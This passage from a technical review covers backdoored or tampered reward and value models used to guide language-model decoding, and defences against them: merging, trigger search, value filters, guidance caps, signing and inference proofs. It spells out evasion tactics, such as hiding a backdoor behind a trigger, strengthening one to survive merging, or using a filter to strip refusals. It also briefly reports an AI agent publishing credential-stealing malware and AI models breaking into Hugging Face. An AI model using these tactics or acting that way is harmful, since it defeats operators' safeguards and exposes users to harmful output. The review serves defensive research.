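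Training from scratch was necessary. When Pathmanathan and Huang instead trained the existing reward model further on the corrections alone, its accuracy fell from 68.8 to 51.5 per cent, close to chance. An operator who has downloaded a reward model without its training data might be able to use this method to find the model's mistakes but not to repair them.

The experiments included no deliberately tampered model. REFORM's search seems well suited to a reward model that is hostile on one topic, because guidance would quickly lead to the harmful answers the model overrates. But the auditor would have to choose prompts on that topic. If the labels are correct, the reward model fits the pairs on that topic worst, so REFORM's usual selection would skip them.

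REFORM would almost certainly miss a secret trigger if none of the prompts contained it. An attacker who knew about the test could therefore evade it, without weakening the attack, by confining the hostile preference to triggered prompts. If the training data was poisoned, REFORM could make the problem worse, because it treats the existing labels as correct and would add new examples that support the poisoned ones. The search also misses some overrated answers on ordinary prompts. A longer shortlist of tokens found more of them, but the text became less readable, and Pathmanathan and Huang say that generating every possible failure may be impractical.

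### Averaging two models

An operator can try to repair a reward model without first diagnosing the tampering, by merging it with another model that started from the same base. Merging averages the two models' weights, number by number. Tong and colleagues tried this on their poisoned judges, merging a judge that gives marks with one that picks the better of two answers. Developers already merge these two kinds of judge to get both abilities in one model, so the defence adds little work.

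The table shows results for the judge that scores answers, with the same rare-word trigger as before. Without poisoning, the attacker's answers averaged between 1.3 and 1.5 out of 5.

| Attacker | Average mark, before → after merging | Answers given the top mark | Agreement with GPT-4o-mini on normal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts text on the web | 2.33 → 2.38 | 1.25% → 1.25% | 55.0% → 35.0% |
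| Annotates the data | 2.96 → 1.60 | 25.0% → 0% | 46.2% → 42.5% |
| Publishes the judge | 4.90 → 1.62 | 93.8% → 0% | 45.0% → 53.8% |

Merging removed almost all of the strongest attack's effect. Further training on clean data was nearly as effective, cutting the share of top marks from 93.8 to 6.25 per cent, but agreement on normal answers fell to 35 per cent. Showing the judge five worked examples in its prompt left the share of top marks at 75 per cent. Against the weakest attack, merging reduced agreement by 20 percentage points (16 of 80 answers) without lowering the inflated average.

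The usual explanation is dilution, meaning that if only one of the two models has a backdoor, averaging roughly halves the weight change that produces it. Here both judges were poisoned, but merging still worked, possibly because the two backdoors led to different outputs (a high score in one judge and a choice between answers in the other) and so didn't reinforce each other. That protection would disappear if both models had learned the same backdoor from the same data, and in the extreme case of two identical models, averaging would change nothing.

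Halving a backdoor may also be less effective in a reward model that ranks answers. Suppose a reward model normally scores the safe answer 2 points higher, and the trigger shifts the difference by 4 points toward the harmful one. If merging with a clean model exactly halves the shift, the two answers tie. If the trigger shifts the difference by 5 points, the harmful answer still scores half a point higher after merging, which is enough for best-of-N to select it. Real networks don't behave this neatly, but the example shows how an attacker who expected merging could compensate by planting a stronger backdoor.

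Tong and colleagues tested merging on judges that write out their scores, not on reward models with a numerical output, and they didn't test a stronger backdoor designed to survive merging. The great advantage of merging is that the operator doesn't need to know the trigger. It might also weaken hostility on a single topic if the other model is honest about it, but it doesn't show the operator whether the reward model had been tampered with.

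### Looking for an unknown trigger

Recent methods try to find a backdoor with no information about its trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) has a language model inspect itself and propose possible triggers. The Trigger-in-the-Haystack scanner (2026) gets a language model to leak memorised poisoned training examples. Both methods require a model that can generate text. They might work on a judge that explains its scores, but an ordinary reward model produces only a score, so it cannot propose a trigger or repeat its training data.

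A third method needs only the model's internal activity. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a suspect model and a public model that they assume is clean. They train the clean model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The researchers then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for the prompts where the two models' activity differs most.

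The trigger is unlikely to be in the larger set either, but the set may contain prompts close to it, which can also produce unusual differences. One test model had a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for the Harry Potter books. The difference between this model and the copy was 204 standard deviations larger on prompts that triggered the backdoor than on ordinary prompts, and 3.7 larger on prompts that came close to triggering it. A person reading the highest-ranked prompts could start to guess the trigger's subject.

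Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts without being told that any backdoor existed, although the researchers had asked for a few groups close to the triggers. The eight backdoored models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, where 1 means that the most relevant groups fill the top ten places in the right order. Random ordering scored about 0.02 or less. Two of the eight were language models poisoned through their preference data with Rando and Tramèr's attack.

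The researchers also considered an attacker who knows the method but not which prompts the defender will use. This attacker trains the suspect model so that its activity stays close to the clean model's on prompts that nearly match the trigger. They report that this didn't hide the backdoor without also weakening it. They tested only this kind of evasion, so other attacks may do better.

A scorer that is hostile on a common topic could be harder to catch than one with a rare trigger. If the 10,000 ordinary prompts include that topic, the copy will learn the hostile behaviour too, and the difference between the copy and the scorer will shrink. The defender could leave the topic out, but only if they already suspect it.

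All the models in these tests were language models. In principle the method could also work on a reward or value model, since these have internal activity to match too. The defender would use prompts paired with full or partial answers. Haselhorst and colleagues didn't try this. But a reward model's activity has to reflect the quality of an answer as well as its subject, so an unusual answer might produce as large a difference as a planted preference.

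## Limiting and verifying the value model in use

Inspection may not reveal whether a value model has been tampered with, so some safeguards work while the system runs. An operator can limit how far the model's scores move the policy, check the finished text, and verify that the system is using the approved files. Researchers designed several of these methods to improve safety with an untampered value model, and the methods behave very differently when the model has been tampered with.

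### Filtering tokens by value

Reweighting changes token probabilities even when the policy's answer would have been safe without it. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov et al., ICML 2026) proposes a filter that interferes less often. A value model predicts V, the probability that the finished answer will be safe. The filter removes every token whose V is below a threshold c and leaves the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged.

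Suppose a jailbreak prompt leaves the policy with a 30 per cent chance of refusing, a 60 per cent chance of complying and a 10 per cent chance of anything else. If only the compliant opening falls below the threshold, the filter removes it, so the chance of refusing rises to 75 per cent and the chance of anything else rises to 25 per cent. Einbinder and colleagues proved that if V is exact, the filter never lowers the expected safety of the answer to any prompt.

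They also bounded how often the filter interferes with an answer that would have been safe. Let p be the probability that the unguided policy answers a prompt safely. The odds of an unsafe ending start at (1 − p)/p and change with each token. Among answers that end safely, these odds drift neither up nor down on average. A non-negative quantity of this kind has at most a one-in-m chance of ever reaching m times its starting value, a result known as Ville's inequality. The filter acts only when the odds pass (1 − c)/c, so

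chance of an unnecessary intervention ≤ c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, the odds start at 1/9 and would have to rise 36-fold to pass 4. The filter therefore disturbs at most one safe answer in 36, or 2.8 per cent.

The proof assumes the true V, but a trained value model only estimates it, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold c by calibration. They collect policy answers that a judge has labelled safe, and choose c so that the filter interferes with at most a chosen share, α, of such answers. This guarantee holds for new prompts from the same source, even if the value estimates are poor.

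The table shows the share of harmless answers on three public test sets. For the last two columns, the researchers added random noise to the value estimates, with a spread twice that of the estimates.

| Test set | No guidance | Filter | Reweighting | Filter, noisy values | Reweighting, noisy values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 93.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 93.5% | 79.5% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
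| BeaverTails | 86% | 92.5% | 88.5% | 89.5% | 87.0% |

The filter did better than reweighting in 14 of 15 comparisons at different noise levels. But the researchers got these results by setting α at 45, 85 and 65 per cent, which allowed the filter to disturb a large share of safe answers. The same Llama model also labelled the value model's training data and judged the final answers, which probably inflates the scores of every method that used those values.

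### A filter that removes refusals

Random noise is a much gentler test than a hostile value model. In the earlier example, the aligned policy refuses with probability 0.97, complies with probability 0.02 and does something else with probability 0.01. If a hostile value model rates only the refusal below the threshold, the filter removes it and compliance rises to 67 per cent. If the value model also rejects the third option, compliance rises to 100 per cent. Reweighting had to add 5 to the compliant opening's log-score to raise compliance to 75 per cent. The filter has no guidance strength that could be lowered to limit the effect, because it sets the probability of a rejected token to zero.

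The practical version is somewhat weaker. The software draws up to K tokens from the policy and keeps the first one that passes. A compliant opening with probability 0.02 appears only 18 per cent of the time in 10 draws, but 87 per cent of the time in 100. If no draw passes, the software uses the one with the highest value, so a hostile value model determines the fallback too. An operator who doubts the value model could use the policy's first draw as the fallback instead.

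The bound based on the true V does not cover hostile estimates, but calibration still gives some protection. If no token in the policy's own answer falls below the threshold, the software leaves that answer unchanged. A hostile filter can therefore make a safe answer unsafe only where it intervenes, which happens for at most a share α of safe answers. If 90 per cent of the unguided answers are safe and α is 5 per cent, the unsafe share can rise from 10 per cent to at most 14.5 per cent. This limit holds only if the operator calibrates the same value model that is used in deployment, with honestly assigned safety labels.

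The limit is an average over all prompts, so an attacker can concentrate all the permitted changes on the prompts that matter to the attack. If 4 per cent of the safe calibration answers are refusals of harmful requests, a value model that removes all of those refusals and changes nothing else stays within a 5 per cent limit. Calibrating separately on harmful requests would mostly fix this, because the 5 per cent limit would then apply to the refusals themselves. It would not help against a secret trigger that is missing from the calibration prompts.

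Einbinder and colleagues' value model is a small three-layer network that reads the policy's internal activity, so many operators could train their own. The researchers encourage model providers to release safety and value classifiers for public use. That would save operators work, but many systems would then depend on the same downloaded file.

### Immune

*Immune* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) uses a safety reward to defend models that read both images and text. At each step, it takes k tokens from the policy and estimates the safety reward of the answers that would follow each one. It then divides this estimate by a constant and adds the result to the token's log-probability. This is the reweighting rule with safety as the reward, and the constant corresponds to 1/β. On the open model LLaVA-1.6, Immune cut the success rate of text-based jailbreaks by 57.82 per cent compared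 with the unguided model, and by 16.78 per cent compared with the best rival defence.

The argument for Immune is that a defender who can respond to an attack is never worse off than one who has to commit in advance. Developers finish safety training before the attacker starts looking for a prompt that defeats it, while Immune acts after the attacker has chosen the prompt.

An attacker who has tampered with the reward model removes this advantage, because the response then depends on the attacker's scores. If the reward favored harm, Immune would work in essentially the same way as the Jailbreak Value Decoding attack, which also scored a shortlist of the policy's tokens at each step. Immune's mathematical guarantee offers no protection, because it measures safety by the reward itself. With a hostile reward, it would guarantee answers that score well for harm.

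Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the reward model is open to attack and note that well-trained safety rewards are often available online. An operator who downloads one for defence also takes on supply-chain risk.

### Capping the strength of guidance

An operator can limit a hostile scorer's influence by clipping its scores to a range from 0 to 1 and fixing β. With β = 1, the odds between any two tokens can change by at most a factor of e, about 2.7. In the running example, the probability of the compliant opening could rise from 2 per cent to at most 5.3 per cent. With β = 5, it could reach 75 per cent.

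Einbinder and colleagues derived a general limit for reweighting. If the value estimates are wrong by at most η, the probability of any set of next tokens differs from its probability under correct values by at most tanh(βη/2), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1. For the largest possible error, η = 1, the limit is about 10 percentage points at β = 0.2, 46 points at β = 1 and 99 points at β = 5.

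Even when guidance is limited at each token, its effects add up over an answer. With β = 1, a scorer that favours each of five opening tokens can have as much effect as one that adds 5 to the log-score of a single token. An operator could instead set a budget for the whole answer and reduce the guidance as the scorer uses up that budget. A total budget of 3 would prevent any answer from becoming more than about 20 times as likely, the same limit as best-of-20. This would limit token-level guidance in roughly the way that a cap on coverage limits a choice among finished answers.

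Caps restrict untampered scorers as much as tampered ones. If a jailbreak has cut the policy's chance of refusing to 2 per cent, an untampered safety scorer with β = 1 can raise it only to 5.3 per cent. A tight cap therefore suits a scorer that adjusts style or helpfulness much better than one the operator needs for safety.

### Shortlists, fallbacks and direction

Restricting the choice to the policy's k most likely tokens gives little protection when a compliant opening is among them. In the running example, only k = 1 would exclude it, and with only one token to choose from, the scorer has no effect. An operator can also reject text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. In Qian and colleagues' tests of the Reward Stealing Attack, perplexity filters and top-k limits gave only partial protection.

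Another option is to compare the guided and unguided probabilities at each token and return to the unguided policy when they differ too much. When the tampered scorer in the example raises compliance from 2 to 75 per cent, the KL divergence at that token is about 2.4. A per-token limit of 1 would catch this, but a limit on the average over a long answer might not.

An untampered safety scorer has to cause a divergence of the same size to restore a refusal that a jailbreak has suppressed, so the fallback would switch the defence off just when it was needed. KL divergence measures how far the probabilities have moved, but it doesn't distinguish a move toward refusal from a move away from it.

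*Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes SafeCoDe, a defence in which a judge model classifies the picture and the request together as safe or unsafe. For the first few tokens, the software raises the scores of words typical of refusals if the verdict is "unsafe" and lowers them if it is "safe". Lowering the scores reduces refusals of harmless requests, but a hostile judge could use it to suppress refusals in the part of the answer where safety training has the most effect.

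An operator could allow only the upward adjustment. A tampered judge could then make the system refuse harmless requests, which users would notice, or apply no adjustment, which would leave the policy's own 97 per cent refusal rate in place. SafeCoDe would lose its means of correcting an overcautious policy, but that seems a reasonable trade-off for a scorer used only for safety.

### Checking the finished text

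A classifier run on the finished answer can block harmful text regardless of how it was generated. Like the filter in best-of-N, the classifier should come from a different publisher than the scorer, and it should also be trained on different data.

How often users receive harmful text also depends on what the system does after the classifier rejects an answer. Suppose a hostile scorer makes 75 per cent of answers harmful, and the classifier misses one harmful answer in ten and accepts every harmless one. If the system sends a fixed refusal after each rejection, users receive harmful text 7.5 per cent of the time. If it generates new answers until one passes, the figure rises to 23 per cent, because each retry is another chance for harmful text to get past the classifier.

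With this check, the system can't show the user any text until the classifier has processed it. The classifier also has weaknesses, including the sensitivity to style that safety judges have shown. A scorer could exceed 7.5 per cent if its publisher knew which classifier the operator used and trained the scorer to favour answers that the classifier misses.

### A helper model that can't change the output

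Speculative decoding also uses a second model during generation, but in its exact form that model does not influence the main model's output. A small draft model quickly proposes several tokens, and the large main model checks them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note in *Secure Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (October 2026) that Google uses the technique in products including AI Overviews in its search engine.

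Let d be the draft model's probability for a token and q the main model's. The software accepts a proposed token with probability q/d, or always if q is larger than d. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens that have a higher probability under the main model than under the draft model, with each token's chance proportional to the difference.

Suppose a hostile draft model proposes refusal 5 per cent of the time, compliance 90 per cent and anything else 5 per cent. The main model's probabilities for the same three outcomes are the usual 97, 2 and 1 per cent.

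| Opening | Draft proposes | Chance of acceptance | Accepted | Added after rejections | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Compliance | 0.90 | 0.022 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

The final probabilities are exactly the main model's, so the hostile draft model can only slow decoding. It does this by making proposals that the software rejects 92 per cent of the time.

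Some systems relax the check to gain speed. If the software in this example added 0.1 to every acceptance probability below 1, compliance would rise from 2 per cent to 11. Zhang and colleagues tested six relaxed methods on two pairs of models. Each pair had a main model with 8 billion parameters and an untampered draft model from the same family with about 1 billion or fewer. The table shows how often each system resisted 200 jailbreak attempts and how often it solved school mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues report most of these results as a share of the gap between the main and draft models, so the middle two columns have been converted to ordinary percentages.

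| Test | Main model alone | Exact check | Relaxed checks, average | Draft model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, jailbreaks resisted | 90% | 91% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 3, jailbreaks resisted | 92% | 84% | 66% | 11% |
| Qwen3, mathematics solved | 93% | 93% | 90% | 50% |
| Llama 3, mathematics solved | 82% | 81% | 79% | 41% |

Relaxing the check lowered mathematics scores by a few points and resistance to jailbreaks by about 17 or 18 points, compared with the exact check. With several methods, safety began to fall when the system accepted about 30 per cent of the draft tokens, while mathematics and coding scores did not fall until about 70 per cent. A developer who tested only the usual abilities would probably have missed the loss of safety. The exact check should have matched the main model, so Llama's drop from 92 to 84 per cent with it is odd. The drop may come from rounding differences,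 and it means part of Llama's loss isn't due to relaxing the check.

The explanation again lies in the opening of the answer. The relaxed systems departed furthest from the main model in the first few tokens, and the outcome of a jailbreak depended mostly on those tokens, whereas a mistake at any point can spoil a calculation. Zhang and colleagues therefore kept the exact check for the opening and relaxed it afterwards. Strictly checking the first token was enough to restore Qwen's average resistance to the main model's level, while Llama needed the first four checked. This had very little effect on speed.

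Guided decoding can't apply the exact check to the whole answer, because a value model that never changed the policy's probabilities would be useless. But an operator could turn guidance off for the first few tokens so that the policy alone decides whether to refuse. This should work well when the value model scores style or helpfulness. It would make an untampered safety scorer less effective, and a tampered scorer of any kind could still influence later tokens.

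### Tampered files on public hubs

Limits on the scores matter less if the operator can be sure that the value model is trustworthy. A first step is to check that nobody has swapped or altered the model file, since recent cases show that attackers misuse public collections of models.

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, November 2026) reports a scan of all 3,273,389 public repositories on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. The scan found five malicious language models with 2,428 downloads in total. The attackers had tampered with the files outside the weights, hiding a malicious program in two of them and adding concealed instructions to the template that formats each conversation in the other three.

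The same month, an AI agent published fake models containing a program that steals passwords and keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled 13 repositories that day. A Russian report from October, Antipov's *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (2026), describes many counterfeit models that mined cryptocurrency, including a popular one that contained no neural network. Two OpenAI models also broke into Hugging Face itself during an evaluation in July, as Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*.

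None of these reports lists a reward or value model among the tampered files, so the evidence that tampered scorers can do harm still comes from experiments. The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring, because a scan for malicious programs and hidden instructions doesn't test which outputs a model has learned to score highly, and a reward model trained on poisoned data would have passed.

### Checksums and signatures

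A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing a single character produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) describes using a SHA-256 hash to identify a malicious model without downloading it. By 29 November, Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories that Düzgün found. KIberblick then checked a model on another site, Ollama, and found that its hash matched that of one of the malicious files. The copy was still available and had been downloaded 173 times.

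A checksum can show that two files are identical, but not that either is safe. An attacker who can replace a file on a website can often also replace the checksum posted beside it. A digital signature addresses the second problem. The publisher signs the checksums with a private key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who breaks into the website but doesn't have the private key can't sign the checksum of an altered file.

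The current specifications come mainly from industry groups. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced free software, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), for signing models of any format and size. In June, the foundation published a common specification, which it presents as a way to verify a model's integrity and origin (OpenSSF, 2025). The Coalition for Secure AI approved its own guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (CoSAI, 2025), that September. NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting the OpenSSF specification, according to HiddenLayer, a security company whose staff helped lead the project.

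A signature protects an operator only if the operator checks who signed. The counterfeit models would have failed a check for the real developer's signature. The people behind Düzgün's five models could have signed their own files with valid signatures.

A signature on the weights alone doesn't protect settings such as the sign of the scores, the guidance strength or the filter's threshold. The signing software can sign a collection of files, so an operator can sign the weights and settings together and configure the system not to start if either has changed.

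### Poisoning before the signature

Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes signing as confirmation that a model is exactly what its creators intended. A poisoned scorer can be signed without being what its creators intended, because the software signs whatever file the training produced. If a dishonest annotator has planted a backdoor through the preference data, an honest company will train the reward model, test it, find nothing wrong and sign it. The valid signature will then protect the backdoored file from later changes. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) lists a replaced model and a model trained on poisoned data as different risks.

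Signed records of training data can help with the second risk, but only indirectly. Such a record lists the datasets used to train a model, with a checksum for each. Sharif proposes these records, along with signatures for weights, deployed copies of a model and individual outputs, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft is one person's proposal and not yet a standard.

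A record proves which examples the developer used, but it doesn't prove that their labels are correct, because the checksum of a poisoned dataset covers the false labels too. If someone later discovers the poisoning, operators can use the record to find every scorer trained on that dataset. Auditors can also use it to identify which data to obtain for an inspection.

### Proving which weights produced an output

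A signature covers a stored file. If the scorer runs on another company's servers, the operator may also want evidence that the company loaded and used the approved file. The operator could confirm this by repeating the whole computation, but that would remove the reason to have another company run the scorer. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a check that requires less computation.

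As the server runs a model, it records the intermediate results of each layer and calculates a commitment from them, which is a short code that fixes the results without revealing them. The server sends this code with its answer, and the client chooses which layers to examine only after receiving it. The server then has to reveal some of the recorded numbers from those layers and prove that they match the code. The client recalculates those numbers from the approved weights. A server that used different weights will have recorded different numbers, and it can't change them after learning which ones the client will check.

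The table compares this method with two earlier ones on LLaMA2-13B, a 2023 model that took 10.2 seconds to produce its answer. zkLLM proves every operation mathematically. TOPLOC compares a fingerprint of the model's final activity, so the client has to run the model too.

| Method | Time to make the proof | Time to check it | Client's graphics memory | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 s | 3.95 s | None | 100% |
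| TOPLOC | 0.141 s | 0.081 s | 71 GB | 82.6% |
| TensorCommitments | 0.099 s | 0.012 s | None | 96.0% |

TensorCommitments added 0.97 per cent to the server's time and 0.12 per cent to the client's. On three newer models, the server's extra time stayed below 1 per cent and the detection rate was between 94.9 and 96.3 per cent. The complete proof took about 80 times as long as generating the answer, which is too slow for nearly any live service.

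Verification adds little overhead because the client checks only a sample. Suppose someone has altered one layer, so that 1 per cent of its recorded numbers are wrong. If the client examines that layer half the time and checks 100 numbers in it, the chance of catching the change is 0.5 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), or about 32 per cent. Over ten answers it rises to 98 per cent. Sampling therefore works well against a permanently replaced scorer, and less well against an operator who substitutes a hostile scorer for one chosen request. Baser and colleagues choose some of the layers at random, so that a dishonest operator can't learn which ones are always safe to alter.

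The method also requires a trusted party to set up the system and keep certain numbers secret. The experiments covered language models writing text, not scorers. For guided decoding, the operator would need proofs for the policy, the scorer and the step that combines them. The scorer may run on 20 candidate tokens at every position, so even a little extra computation per run could add up.

Baser and colleagues point out that the commitment checks "do not establish provenance". The proof checks the computation but takes the approved weights as given. If the operator approved a reward model with a backdoor, the server can run it faithfully on a triggered prompt, return a high score for the harmful answer and pass every check.
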